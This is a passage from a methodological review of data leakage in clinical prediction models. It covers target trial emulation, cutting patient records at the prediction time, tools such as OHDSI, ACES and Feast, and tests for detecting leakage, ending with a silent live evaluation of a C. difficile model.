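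The result depends entirely on the path assumed for the protein level over time. Every version assumes that the level was lower when the patients were healthy. If people inherit a level and keep it, a measurement at the time of the heart attack is as good as an earlier one, and the reported association stands. Yuan and colleagues argue against steady levels with hospital data on 7,128 patients who had repeated tests. The standard deviation of one person's results averaged 12.2 mg/dl, against a mean of 49.4 mg/dl. This shows that levels fluctuate, but a level can fluctuate for decades without rising before a heart attack.

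The other finding concerned olive oil. A Spanish study asked heart attack patients about their diet over the previous year and found that the heaviest users of olive oil had a lower risk. An Italian study that asked about the previous two years did not find this. Yuan and colleagues imitated both designs using diet surveys from the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running American cohort. They drew on 3,188 women with a heart attack and 94,893 possible controls, and repeated the matching and analysis 200 times for each look-back period. Olive oil appeared protective with a one-year look-back. The apparent benefit faded as the period lengthened, and at two years only 41% of the simulated studies found a significant result.

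Yuan and colleagues call the protective effect an artefact of the method. Their simulation supports the weaker conclusion that the strength of the association depends on the look-back period, which would explain why one study found an effect and the other did not. Whether a simulated study reaches significance also depends on its size. The 41% of repetitions that reached significance is far more than the 5% or so that chance alone would normally produce, although all the repetitions drew on the same heart attack patients. The fading of the association could mean that recent diet matters most, or that people had begun to eat differently as their health changed.

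Studies that follow people forwards do find an association between olive oil and lower cardiovascular risk, so it is not just a product of looking back from the heart attack. *Olive oil consumption and risk of cardiovascular disease and all-cause mortality* (Xia, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) combined 13 such cohorts and found a 15% lower risk of cardiovascular disease in people who consumed more. PACE-CME's *Higher olive oil consumption associated with lower CV and CHD risk* (2020) summarises a similar result from two large American cohorts. The association may still not be causal, because people who buy olive oil probably differ from others in income and the rest of their diet.

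### Target trial emulation

A randomised trial avoids immortal time by design, because each participant qualifies, is randomly assigned a treatment and enters follow-up on the same day. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) proposes that researchers who work from records copy this structure. *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* (Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in two steps, in which the researcher writes the protocol of the trial that would answer the question and then imitates it with the recorded data.

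The protocol covers eligibility, the treatment strategies, how patients are assigned to them, the follow-up period, the outcome, the effect of interest and the analysis. Time zero, when follow-up begins, serves the same purpose in a causal question as the prediction time does in a forecast.

| | Prediction model | Emulated trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | qualify on what is on record at the prediction time | meet the eligibility criteria at time zero |
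| Information from the start | predictors available by then | the treatment each patient starts then, and the characteristics that influenced the choice |
| Outcomes | only those after the prediction time | only those after time zero |

In the inert-drug example, an emulated trial would start at month 6 with the 800 patients who are alive and have never taken the drug. It would compare the 400 who start the drug that day with the 400 who do not. Mortality would be 20% in both groups.

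Requiring that nobody has taken the drug before can change a study's result. Hansford and colleagues describe an analysis in which women already on hormone therapy had less heart disease than non-users, although a later randomised trial found that the therapy raised the risk. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting were less likely to be among the current users, who were therefore mostly women who had tolerated the therapy. When other researchers used the same data to compare women just starting the therapy with women who were not, they found an increased risk similar to the trial's.

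Sometimes a patient's treatment is still undecided at time zero. Suppose a researcher wants to compare "start the drug at month 6" with "never start", with time zero at month 0. Every patient fits both strategies at that point, so in the clone-censor-weight method the researcher copies each patient and puts one copy in each group. In each group, 200 of the 1,000 copies die by month 6. The researcher then stops following the 400 copies in each group whose patients did not keep to that group's strategy. The remaining 400 each count double to represent all 800 survivors, and 20% of them die after month 6. Each group ends with 360 deaths per 1,000, or 36%, the figure a trial would have given.

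Doubling is correct here only because patients got the drug regardless of their health. In real records, doctors choose who gets the drug, so the weights have to reflect how likely each patient was to start it.

A patient can also qualify at many times. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a woman who is eligible for a study of hormone therapy in each of 120 months. The researcher can pick one of those months, such as the first or a random one, or start a new emulated trial in every month, much as a hospital might run a prediction model every 12 hours. The researcher cannot pick the month based on what happened to her later.

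### Why clean timing does not make a model causal

Aligning starting times does not remove confounding, in which a common cause influences both the treatment and the outcome. Hernán and Robins stress that the emulation fails if the database lacks the patient characteristics that guided treatment choice. Causal interpretation of a prediction model has the same weakness, even if every predictor was available when the prediction was made.

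van Geloven and colleagues illustrate this with PREDICT, a model built on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand that estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. One predictor is whether the person takes blood pressure drugs at the start. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes the drugs and has a blood pressure of 120, the model gives a risk of 15%. If the user changes only the entry for the drugs to "no", the risk drops to 11%. The drugs do not add four points of risk. People who take them are likely to have had high blood pressure diagnosed earlier, and the model has no predictor for that diagnosis.

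In symbols, let $Y$ be the outcome, $A$ the treatment and $X$ the other predictors. The model estimates

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X = x,\ A = a)$$

which is the risk among people with characteristics $x$ who happened to receive treatment $a$. Her doctor needs

$$P(Y^{a} = 1 \mid X = x)$$

where $Y^{a}$ is the outcome that a person would have under treatment $a$, whether or not she actually received it. Randomisation makes the two equal for a treatment given at the start, because chance decides who gets it. In ordinary records they can differ by any amount.

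Leaving the treatment out of the model does not solve the problem, because the model then predicts risk under the care that past patients received. A well-known model of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a low risk, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. If doctors had used the score to decide whom to send home, they would have withheld that care. Training only on treated patients also fails, because doctors chose which patients to treat. All 58 studies in a review of an artificial lung treatment included only patients who received it, yet the stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whom to treat.

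Methods for prediction under interventions estimate $P(Y^{a} = 1 \mid X = x)$ directly, so that a doctor can compare a patient's risk with and without the treatment. van Geloven and colleagues ask developers to state which treatment decision the model should inform, and to set time zero at the moment of that decision. Predictors must predate the treatment, which excludes mediators such as the respiratory diseases in the smoking example. Developers also need the dates when patients started and stopped treatment, and every characteristic that influenced both the treatment choice and the outcome. They cannot confirm from the records that they have all of these characteristics, because a doctor may have acted on something that nobody wrote down.

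## Building predictors that stop at the prediction time

Forecasting and causal estimation both require predictors that describe the patient at time zero. Researchers usually have to reconstruct that state from a record that continues past time zero, and the order in which they process the record determines whether later entries affect the predictors.

### The procedure

1. Choose a prediction time $t$ that staff could have identified when it arrived, such as 24 hours after admission, and select patients by what was on record then. This rules out times counted back from the outcome and groups chosen by discharge codes.
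2. Give every entry an availability time as well as an event time. Otherwise a blood result counts as known from the moment the nurse drew the blood.
3. In each source table, delete every row whose event time or availability time is later than $t$. This removes later entries while they still have dates.
4. Join the shortened tables, then compute the summaries. A maximum or a count can then draw only on rows that survived the cut.
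5. For each predictor, store the latest availability time among the rows that the program read, and stop the run if it is later than $t$. This catches programming mistakes in steps 3 and 4.
6. Divide the patients into training and test sets, and fit gap-filling and scaling on the training patients only. This stops the test patients' values from influencing the model.
7. Attach the labels last, taking them from the full record by event time. Until then the table has no outcome column that a join or a gap-filling method could use by accident.

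Step 6 also matches clinical use, where the hospital scores one new patient at a time with the averages stored from training. Yang and colleagues applied the same principle to their list of diagnosis and drug codes, leaving out any code that appeared only in test patients. For data cleaning, Albu and colleagues advise correcting implausible measurements with an automatic rule that uses only earlier values, because nobody will correct a patient's chart by hand before each live prediction.

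### Cutting before joining

The order of steps 3 and 4 comes from LEAP, the Leakage-Excluded Early-Availability Protocol, which *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* introduces for student records. For two source tables $S_1$ and $S_2$, LEAP allows only the join

$$S_1^{(\le t)} \bowtie S_2^{(\le t)}$$

where the superscript means that the table contains only rows up to time $t$, and $\bowtie$ matches rows that belong to the same person.

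Suppose the invented patient received a painkiller at hour 5. A researcher joins the drug table to the laboratory table by admission number, which pairs the painkiller with each of her three lactate results. The researcher then keeps only the pairs whose drug time is at or before hour 24. All three pairs pass, including the one with the lactate of 6.4 from hour 60, because the filter applies only to the drug time. Removing rows after hour 24 from both tables before the join leaves one pair.

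The student paper measured how much records from after the prediction time inflate performance. It used 32,593 enrolments in 22 course runs at the Open University in Britain to predict who would pass. With records cut at day 7, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.715. Adding records from after day 7 raised it to 0.967. Adding only the later assessment records (submissions and grades) raised it to 0.962, so they account for nearly all of the inflation.

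The rule also applies to hospital data because it refers only to rows and times. Like a blood test, an assignment has two times, because the student submits it on one day and sees the grade on another. The Open University data do not include the release dates of grades, so the researchers assumed that students saw their scores as soon as they submitted the work. They state this assumption, but it amounts to filtering on event time. By day 56 the average score was the most important predictor in the best model, so the later results depend heavily on the assumption.

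Researchers using hospital data must also remove patients who have died or left by the prediction time, because a hospital stay ends when either happens, whereas a course ends on a scheduled date. The student study counts withdrawal from the course as a failure and does not describe removing students who had withdrawn before the cutoff. If those students were kept, the model was tested partly on failures that had already happened.

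### The provenance check

Step 5 also comes from LEAP. For patient $i$ and a group of predictors $g$, such as everything computed from lactate, the program stores the provenance time

$$T_{i,g} = \max\{\, a(r) : \text{the program read entry } r \text{ to compute } g \,\}$$

and continues only if $T_{i,g} \le t$. LEAP has a single timestamp for each record. The version here uses the availability time $a(r)$, which a hospital record requires. For the invented patient at hour 24, three ways of cutting the laboratory table give these results:

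| How the researcher cuts the table | Highest lactate | Latest event time | Latest availability time | Check at hour 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By availability time | 1.8 | hour 6 | hour 6 | passes |
| By event time | 2.1 | hour 23 | hour 25 | stops the run |
| No cut | 6.4 | hour 60 | hour 60 | stops the run |

If the program had stored event times instead, the middle row would have passed, because 23 is less than 24. A check that uses the same wrong times as the filter repeats the filter's error, so it can reveal coding mistakes but not that a timestamp means something other than the researcher assumed.

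The check also works on whole rows, and a single row can mix information from before and after the prediction time. Suppose staff inserted a catheter at hour 2 and removed it at hour 80, and the record stores both times in one row. For a prediction at hour 24, a filter on insertion time keeps the row, but the removal time gives a duration of 78 hours when only 22 had passed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can miss such end times. The researcher has to replace any end time later than $t$ with $t$ before computing a duration.

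Albu and colleagues recommend computing the predictors twice, once from the full admission and once from data supplied in increments up to each prediction time. Any difference means that the first run used data from after the prediction time. This test does not require a log of which rows the program read. It would miss the catheter fault if the researcher built the increments from finished rows, because those rows would already contain the removal time.

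### Single, rolling and landmark predictions

A researcher can make one prediction per admission, repeat it on a schedule (a rolling design), or fit a separate model at each of a few fixed times to the patients still at risk (a landmark design). The invented patient stayed 100 hours, while another patient might go home at hour 30.

| Design | Examples from the 100-hour stay | Examples from the 30-hour stay |
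|---|---|---|
| Single, at hour 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Rolling, every 12 hours from hour 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Landmark, at hours 24, 48, 72 and 96 | 1 in each of 4 models | 1 in the first model |

The single design is the simplest and suits a decision that staff make once, but it doesn't measure how the model performs on day 5.

In the rolling design, the longer stay counts four times as much as the shorter one, and the imbalance can be much larger. In *ACES*, Xu, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) extracted a readmission task from part of MIMIC and got 464,821 examples from 18,908 patients, or about 25 per patient. *Vital Trace* (Qu and Färber, 2026) makes a prediction whenever a measurement changes state, for example when lactate starts to rise. Its 1,000 MIMIC stays produced 80,064 data packets, about 80 per stay, and an unstable patient produces more of them than a stable one who stays equally long.

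One remedy is to weight each training example from patient $i$ by $1/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of examples from that patient, so that every patient counts equally. The weight depends on how long the patient eventually stayed, so using it as a predictor would leak future information. In testing, a hospital needs unweighted predictions to estimate how many alarms a ward will receive, but it should count patients to measure how many dying patients the model finds.

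Rolling examples from one patient also overlap. With a 72-hour horizon, the invented patient's label is "no" at hours 12 and 24 and "yes" at the six later times, but those six examples share most of their data and refer to the same death. Treating them as six independent patients makes the results look more certain than they are. Researchers avoid this by resampling whole patients when they calculate confidence intervals.

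Qu and Färber state that their procedure prevents temporal leakage because the model processes a packet and makes its prediction before moving to the next one. This stops the model from using later packets, but a packet could still contain a result that staff could not yet read, depending on the time used to place the result in the sequence.

The landmark design suits slow diseases. Song, Waitman and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Risk Prediction of Chronic Kidney Disease in Diabetic Patients*, followed 14,039 Kansas patients with type 2 diabetes, 4,785 of whom developed kidney disease. At each full year after the onset of diabetes, they used the data collected so far to predict kidney disease in the next year. A patient could contribute to several of the yearly models. The best method combined these models and had an AUROC of 0.83 in year 2, 0.78 in year 3 and 0.82 in year 4. Different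 patients were eligible each year, so the dip in year 3 is not evidence that predictions became worse for the same patients.

Landmark times depend on how the starting date is defined. Song and colleagues date the onset of diabetes to the first qualifying event, but some of their criteria require abnormal blood sugar on two different days within two years. If onset is the date of the first test, a clinic can't confirm it until the second, and a landmark may already have passed by then.

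### What a gap buys

Besides giving staff time to act, a gap between the prediction and the start of the horizon avoids counting outcomes that happened before the prediction but were recorded late. OHDSI, a research network that develops the OMOP format and software for it, makes this point in the guide to its prediction package. The guide's example predicts stroke after a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and its horizon starts one day after the diagnosis for this reason.

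A gap does nothing about late entries among the predictors. If a table of final diagnosis codes has no dates, the codes leak just as much with a six-hour gap as without one. To protect the predictors, the researcher has to end the observation window earlier, which requires a buffer before $t$ and not a gap after it. Let $e(r)$ be the event time of entry $r$, and suppose no entry takes longer than $d$ hours to become available. If the researcher keeps only entries with $e(r) \le t - d$, then

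$$a(r) \le e(r) + d \le t$$

so the rule holds even though the data contain no availability times. The invented patient's second lactate took two hours. With a one-hour buffer, the cut falls at hour 23 and the result gets in. With a two-hour buffer it stays out. The thyroid result described earlier took eight hours, so one buffer for the whole record would have to be at least that long, and it would discard eight hours of heart rates for no reason. Separate buffers for each table lose less.

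Patients whose outcome falls inside the gap are also hard to handle. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients die after hour 24, ten of them within a six-hour gap. Dropping those ten selects patients using information from after the prediction time. Keeping them with the label "no" trains the model to score some of the sickest patients as low risk. Neither is satisfactory, because the live model will score such patients too. It is reasonable to exclude them from training only, keep them in the test set and report separately how the model ranked them.

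### Entries without a trustworthy time

Some entries have no time, and others have a time other than when they were recorded. Albu and colleagues give the example of a nurse who enters a wound observation at 10:13 and dates it 8:20, her estimate of when she saw the patient. In another example, a nurse does a task at 9:12 and records it at 11:31, but the software stores the planned time of 8:00. A column full of exact hours is a sign that planned times were stored. Extracts may also contain the time an entry was last changed instead of when it was created, so an old entry corrected yesterday looks new.

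When it is uncertain whether an entry was visible at the prediction time, dropping it is the safest treatment and the easiest to defend. LEAP does this by default. Yang and colleagues keep attributes without times only if they are on an approved list of stable attributes. They also convert a patient's final vital status into a dated death event, or omit it if there is no date, so that "deceased" does not appear among baseline facts such as sex and year of birth.

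Diagnosis codes from earlier admissions are often a good substitute, but they also need a delay. If coding can take two weeks, a patient who returns after five days may not yet have final codes from the previous stay. The model should then use codes only from stays that ended at least two weeks before $t$.

The remaining option is to assume a delay and state it. Albu and colleagues suggest placing an untimed entry at the end of its time unit, such as the end of the day for a drug order or the end of the shift for a nursing observation. They also mention the less conservative choice of using the typical time, such as noon if staff order most drugs in the morning. Suppose the invented patient was admitted at 08:00, the model runs at hour 12 (20:00), and a drug order from that day has a date but no time. Under the end-of-day assumption, the order becomes available at midnight, so the model cannot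 use it. Under the noon assumption, the model can use it, which leaks future information if the doctor ordered the drug at 21:00. Running the analysis under both assumptions shows how much the results depend on the choice.

### Software that applies the cut

OHDSI's package requires the researcher to define a prediction problem with a target cohort, an outcome cohort and a time-at-risk, which is OHDSI's term for the horizon. The prediction time is the date a patient enters the target cohort. Fridgeirsson, Reps and colleagues released version 6.6.0 of the package, *Develop Clinical Prediction Models Using the Common Data Model*, in March 2026.

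*Patient-Level Prediction*, Rijnbeek and Reps's chapter in the network's handbook, shows how the package builds the predictor "high blood pressure in the year prior". One patient enters the cohort on 1 June 2000 and has a diagnosis of high blood pressure dated 1 October 2000. Her value is 0 because the diagnosis came after she entered. Another patient's diagnosis is dated a month before entry, so the value is 1.

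The chapter allows data from before "(and on)" the entry date. Including that day is harmless for a yearly forecast after an outpatient visit, but not for hospital care. The invented patient's hour 24 is 08:00 on her second day. If the researcher keeps everything dated up to and including that day, the window runs to midnight, which is hour 40, and includes the lactate of 2.1 that arrived at hour 25. If the researcher stops at the end of the previous day, the window closes at hour 16, which is safe but loses eight hours of data.

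Software cannot prevent leakage when the cohort definition uses data from after the prediction time. In OHDSI's stroke example, a patient enters the cohort at the first record of an irregular heartbeat, but only if another such record, two drug records or a procedure follows. Nobody knows on the day of the first record whether that confirmation will come, and patients who die soon afterwards, perhaps of a stroke, have little chance to qualify. Moving the prediction time to the confirming record fixes this. The example also keeps only patients with at least 364 days of follow-up, which excludes people who left the database before then. OHDSI's guide discusses whether to exempt patients who had the outcome, but either choice uses future data to select the sample.

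MEDS, the Medical Event Data Standard, replaces linked tables with one stream of events per patient. *A Collection of Innovations in Medical AI for patient records in 2024* (2025) calls it a lightweight schema and lists companion tools, including MEDS-Tab, which turns the streams into tables for ordinary models. *FoMoH* (2025), which evaluates models trained on such streams, describes a conversion from OMOP that extracts the patient, the code and a timestamp from the tables for visits, conditions, drugs, procedures and deaths. The conversion does not extract the availability time, but Yang and colleagues add it to their own MEDS files as an extra column.

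ACES, the Automatic Cohort Extraction System, finds prediction times and labels in these streams. The researcher writes a short file that names a trigger, such as admission, and defines the time windows around it and the conditions they must meet. The program searches the records for every trigger, discards those whose windows break the conditions, and returns a table of patients, prediction times and labels. These files make studies easier to repeat. Xu and colleagues, who built ACES, cite an attempt to reproduce published MIMIC studies that could not reliably reconstruct more than half of the cohorts, with many differing in size by up to 25%.

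In the published ACES example for death in hospital, the input window runs from the start of the record to 24 hours after admission and must contain at least five events. Another window requires that the patient neither dies nor leaves in the first 48 hours. This is legitimate if staff use the model at hour 48, though the model then ignores a day of data. If they use it at hour 24, the study has left out everyone who died or went home on the second day. ACES supplies only the prediction times and labels, so the researcher still has to remove data recorded after the prediction time from the predictors.

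Companies that run live models often use a point-in-time join, a database operation that gives each example the values that held at its time. Microsoft's *Offline feature retrieval using a point-in-time join* presents it as a defence against leakage. In Feast, an open-source system for storing model inputs, the join scans backwards from the example's time, up to a limit the user sets, and takes the latest value (*Point-in-time joins*).

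By default, however, Feast filters only on event time. If two rows share an event time, it keeps the one created last, so a correction made weeks afterwards can replace the value that staff saw. An optional setting also requires the creation time to be at or before the example's time. For the invented patient at hour 24, the default join returns a latest lactate of 2.1. The stricter join returns 1.8 if the lookback limit is at least 18 hours, and nothing if the limit is 12 hours. Researchers who read "point-in-time correct" in a methods section should therefore check which time the join used.

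### Models that read event sequences

Many newer models are transformers, neural networks that read a patient's record as a sequence of entries and represent each one by a weighted mix of the others. A causal mask restricts the mix for entry $i$ to entries at or before its position:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a list of numbers that represents entry $j$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight the model gives that entry, and $h_i$ is the result from which the model predicts. Without the mask, the sum would run over the whole record.

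The mask depends on position in the sequence, so it blocks later information only if entries are ordered by when they became available. Suppose a conversion stamps the final diagnosis codes with the admission date. The codes then come first in the sequence, and the condition $j \le i$ lets every later entry attend to them. A model predicting at hour 6 can therefore use the discharge diagnoses, even though the mask works as designed. Yang and colleagues' experiment with backdated codes used a simple regression, but a masked transformer trained on the same files would have access to the same codes.

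Entries that share a date cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. If the record stores only dates, entries within a day end up in an arbitrary order, such as alphabetical order or the order of the source tables. The invented patient's palliative care consultation at hour 90 and her death at hour 100 fall on the same day. Alphabetical order puts "death" before "palliative care", so a model trained to predict the next entry would learn that consultations follow deaths. In the live system, entries arrive in the order staff file them, so the learned order no longer applies.

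If the records show when each item became available, sorting by that time solves the problem, because the final codes then move to the end of the stay or later. If the records have only dates, the researcher can treat each day as a block and let a prediction use only blocks from earlier days. Sorting each day's events in a fixed order, with diagnoses and outcomes after measurements, is a weaker remedy. An evening measurement still comes before a morning diagnosis in the sequence, so a prediction made between the two can use the evening result.

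### What the procedure costs

A strict cut discards some facts that staff already knew. A doctor may have heard a result by telephone before the laboratory filed it. Step 3 also removes an operation booked for the next day, because its event time is later than $t$ even though the booking is already on record. The researcher can recover the operation by entering the booking as a separate event, dated when staff made it.

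Missing audit logs are a harder problem. Albu and colleagues report that most record systems do not keep a full history of changes, and that extracts rarely include it even where it exists. Software therefore needs a default for rows without a creation time. Feast's strict setting drops them, which would leave Yang and colleagues' Colorado extract nearly empty. Yang and colleagues' own program uses the event time instead. The best compromise is probably a buffer based on typical delays, which the researcher could measure by watching the live system for a few weeks.

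Time-window requirements also shrink cohorts. OHDSI's stroke example requires 1,095 days of earlier records so that every patient has a full history. This excludes people who moved to the area last year, so the study cannot show how the model performs on patients with short histories, whom clinics will also see. The guide advises choosing this period to suit the setting where the model will be used. Narrow windows can also leave very few patients. Xu and colleagues used ACES to look for patients whose heart function was reduced within nine months of an electrocardiogram and found 14 among 47,954.

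Albu and colleagues cite an estimate that extracting and preparing hospital data can take a whole team up to three months. Yang and colleagues' conversion of all of MIMIC ran in about eight hours on a machine with 48 processors.

A team that cannot fix everything should first remove undated codes and whole-stay summaries, since backdated diagnoses did far more damage than late results in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Refining the times of blood tests can wait, except in models that use the text of reports or predict only a few hours ahead, because a short delay in those models can determine whether the input already contains the answer.

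## Checking a finished model and reporting its timing

Even a careful team can make a programming mistake when building predictors, and reviewers and hospitals usually receive models that somebody else built. Several checks can reveal whether a finished model uses information recorded after the time of prediction. They range from the weakest, which require only the list of predictors, to the strongest, which requires a live feed from the hospital's record system.

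### Reading the strongest predictors

A clinician can check whether staff could have known each of the most influential predictors at the prediction time. The critics of the hypertension model found the blood pressure drugs this way, but they had to look in an appendix. According to their letter, *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, the article discussed demographic features, chronic diseases and mental illness as important predictors, although none of these was near the top of the full ranking. The check therefore works only if developers publish that ranking.

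A clinician will quickly question a palliative care code in a model meant for use at admission. The corneal scratch in Ramadan and colleagues' model is harder to spot, and a pooled patient vector has no named features for a clinician to review.

Clinicians can also check the data behind the model. In *Hospital acquired pressure injury prediction in surgical critical care patients*, a critical-care nurse compared the extracted values and timestamps with the readable record for 30 randomly chosen patients, 15 of whom had pressure injuries. The team had needed up to ten cases to find an inconsistency in earlier work, so they tripled that number. If a fault affects a share $q$ of records, a random sample of 30 misses it with probability $(1-q)^{30}$, which is 4% when one record in ten is affected and 55% when one in fifty is.

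The nurse could confirm the dates but not the choice of cut-off. The team kept events that occurred before the injury, so a correctly dated entry from the last hour before it would pass, even if staff were supposed to use the model days before the injury.

### Testing each predictor alone

A researcher can also calculate the AUROC of each predictor by itself and investigate any that seem too good. *bioLeak*, the software package by Selçuk Korkmaz, automates this. It converts the AUROC of each predictor into a score

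$$2\,\lvert \text{AUROC} - 0.5 \rvert$$

which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect separation in either direction. By default in Korkmaz's examples, the package flags scores of 0.9 or more, which means an AUROC of at least 0.95 or at most 0.05.

Few leaked entries are that strong on their own. A yes/no entry that appears in the records of a share $s$ of the cases and a share $f$ of the controls has an AUROC of $(1+s-f)/2$ by itself, so its score is $s-f$. The palliative care column in the earlier calculation, present for half of the deaths and 1% of the survivors, scores 0.49. It would pass the test even though it raises the model's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.845. If it were present for 80% of the deaths, it would still score only 0.79. A lower threshold would catch it but would also flag strong legitimate predictors.

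Korkmaz's simulations are consistent with this arithmetic. He added four kinds of leak to artificial data with no real signal, with 50 runs for each kind. The scan flagged the leaked column in all 50 runs where the column was a noisy copy of the outcome, and in none of the other 150.

The package also has a joint test, which combines the predictors into a few summary components and measures how well these together predict the outcome. In the data with no real signal, it flagged 74% of the runs with a leak and 6% of those without. When the data contained real signal, it flagged every run, including those without a leak.

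### Whether statistics can reveal a leak

The hypertension letter states that "there is no statistical method that is capable of pointing out" leakage. A thought experiment supports this for finished tables. Suppose two hospitals produce identical tables with one row per patient, but nurses record the mobility score on the first day at one hospital and at discharge at the other. For a prediction at hour 24, only the score recorded at discharge is a leak, but any calculation gives the same result for both tables.

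Korkmaz's main test has this limitation. The test shuffles the outcome labels many times and checks whether the model's AUROC on the real labels exceeds its AUROCs on the shuffled ones. He ran it on 9,000 simulated data sets, some of which had a "look-ahead" leak, in which a later value of a biomarker replaced the current one. The table gives the share of data sets in which the test was positive.

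| Data | No real signal, 100 samples | No real signal, 1,000 samples | Real signal, 100 samples | Real signal, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 8% | 6% | 57% | 100% |
| Look-ahead leak | 9% | 6% | 65% | 100% |
| Noisy copy of the outcome | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 1,000 samples and real signal, the label-shuffling test was positive for every clean model, because it checks whether a model predicts better than chance, as any useful model does. To save time, Korkmaz shuffled the labels without retraining the model. The package normally retrains it after each shuffle, which reduces false alarms when there is no signal, but a clean model that predicts well would still test positive.

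In the look-ahead simulations without real signal, the later biomarker value contained no information about the outcome, so there was no leak to find. With real signal, it raised the AUROC by only 0.028 on average, compared with 0.244 for the noisy copy. Final diagnosis codes are closer to a noisy copy, so the simulations do not show that the package would miss them. Korkmaz warns against treating the results as a general ranking of how severe different leaks are.

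The letter's claim is therefore right for a finished table, where statistics can only indicate which columns to investigate. The claim doesn't apply to the dated records behind the table, because they allow a direct test.

### Removing suspect groups

If a clinician or a scan flags suspect predictors, the researcher can remove them, retrain the model and see how far the AUROC falls. The letter's critics did this with mechanical ventilation. The fall measures how much the model depends on those predictors, but it does not show that they are illegitimate, because removing legitimate predictors, such as all the vital signs, would lower the AUROC too.

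Removing predictors one at a time can hide a leak. Suppose an order for comfort care marks the same patients as the palliative care column. Removing either column leaves the AUROC at 0.845, and only removing both returns it to 0.70. The researcher should therefore remove all entries that come from the same clinical decision at the same time.

The two versions must also be the same in every other way. Korkmaz illustrates this by predicting survival to three years using gene data from 2,015 ovarian cancer samples in 14 studies.

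| Workflow | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Test on a whole study at a time, 100 genes selected | 0.610 |
| Same, with all 2,000 genes | 0.682 |
| Same genes, samples split at random | 0.717 |
| Same split, with three contaminated columns added | 0.810 |

The contaminated columns added 0.093 of the 0.200 difference between the top and bottom rows, so comparing only those two rows could overstate the columns' effect. Korkmaz notes that the shares depend on the order in which he made the changes.

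### Altering everything after the prediction time

If the researcher has the dated records and the program that builds the predictors, a stronger test is available. The researcher copies the records, alters every entry that became available after the prediction time, and runs the program again. Let $P(R_i, t)$ be the program's output for patient $i$ at time $t$, and let $R_i'$ be the altered record. The program passes if

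$$P(R_i, t) = P(R_i', t)$$

for every patient. Only the labels may change.

Suppose the researcher takes the invented patient at hour 24, changes her lactates of 2.1 and 6.4 to 0.5, and moves the end of her stay from hour 100 to hour 40.

| What the program computes | Original record | Altered record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest lactate filed by hour 24 | 1.8 | 1.8 | passes |
| Highest lactate drawn by hour 24 | 2.1 | 1.8 | fails |
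| Highest lactate in the whole stay | 6.4 | 1.8 | fails |
| Lowest lactate in the whole stay | 1.8 | 0.5 | fails |
| Length of stay | 100 hours | 40 hours | fails |

If the researcher had only raised the later lactate values, the lowest value would have stayed at 1.8 and the faulty program would have passed. It is therefore safest to raise the later values in one run, lower them in another and delete them in a third.

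Changing the time a patient's stay ends, for example from hour 100 to hour 40, also tests the design. If the study sets the prediction time 24 hours before the end of the stay, the prediction time moves from hour 76 to hour 16. If the study requires a stay of 72 hours, the patient disappears from the data. Either change shows that the researchers used future information to choose their examples.

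The test does not depend on how strongly an entry predicts the outcome, so it also finds leaks too weak to change the AUROC, and one patient can be enough to expose a fault. By contrast, Cifci and colleagues compared their model with a version that kept the later entries, which shows that their filter removes something informative, but not that it removes everything it should.

The test relies on the recorded times, so if a data conversion has dated discharge codes to admission, the researcher will treat them as early entries and leave them unaltered. The test also cannot detect signals that clinicians create before the prediction, such as antibiotics already started for sepsis.

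### Rebuilding the data from dated snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of the database as it stood on a particular date. Building the predictors from a snapshot removes the need to trust timestamps, because the copy cannot contain anything that staff entered later. If these predictors differ from those built from the finished records, somebody added or changed an entry after the snapshot.

*Mind the Performance Gap*, by Ötles and colleagues, describes how often hospital data change after staff first record them. Doctors revise the start and end dates of drugs, laboratories rename results as further tests follow, and the flag that marks a result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. The hospital can also reclassify a patient as an inpatient or outpatient during the stay. Ötles and colleagues used records of drugs given instead of drugs ordered because doctors often cancel or change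 orders, though orders are available earlier. They call for systems that can show the database as it stood at any past moment, as one built by Netflix does.

Most hospitals have no such system, and a snapshot of the wrong database can mislead. At the University of Michigan, data took between a day and a week to reach the research database, so a nightly copy of that database would lack results that doctors had already seen. Nightly copies also share the drawback of whole-day windows. For a prediction at hour 24, the invented patient's most recent copy stops at hour 16, and the next one already contains the late lactate.

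### Running the model silently

The strongest check is to run the model on live data without showing its scores to staff. A column that hospitals fill in only after discharge will be empty when the model makes its prediction. Because nobody acts on the scores, they cannot change the outcomes.

Ötles and colleagues tested a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that patients often catch in hospital. The model is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes/no predictors, trained on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017. It scored every eligible patient daily from 10 July 2020 to 30 June 2021, covering 26,864 stays, 188 of them with the infection. The researchers compared this live year with 25,341 stays from the year before, whose data they had extracted afterwards in the usual way.

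They also scored the second extraction of the live year, to separate the effect of the data systems from the effect of changes in patients and care.

| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, extracted afterwards | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, extracted afterwards | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The AUROC fell by 0.011 from the earlier year to the live run. By subtraction, differences in data access lowered it by 0.016, while the change of year raised it by 0.005. The Brier score worsened by 0.023 with the change of year and by only 0.003 from differences in data access.

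The gap in AUROC is small and uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.033 to 0.056. Ötles and colleagues calculated this interval by resampling the two sets of stays separately. The live and re-extracted versions of 2020–21 contain the same patients, so resampling them in pairs would probably give a more precise estimate of the effect of data access. The Brier scores also show that the predicted risks were far too high in both years. About 0.6% of patients became infected, so a model that predicted zero risk for everyone would have had a Brier score of about 0.006.

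To find the source of the difference, the researchers replaced one group of live predictors at a time with the values extracted afterwards. They did this halfway through the study, when the live AUROC was 0.769.

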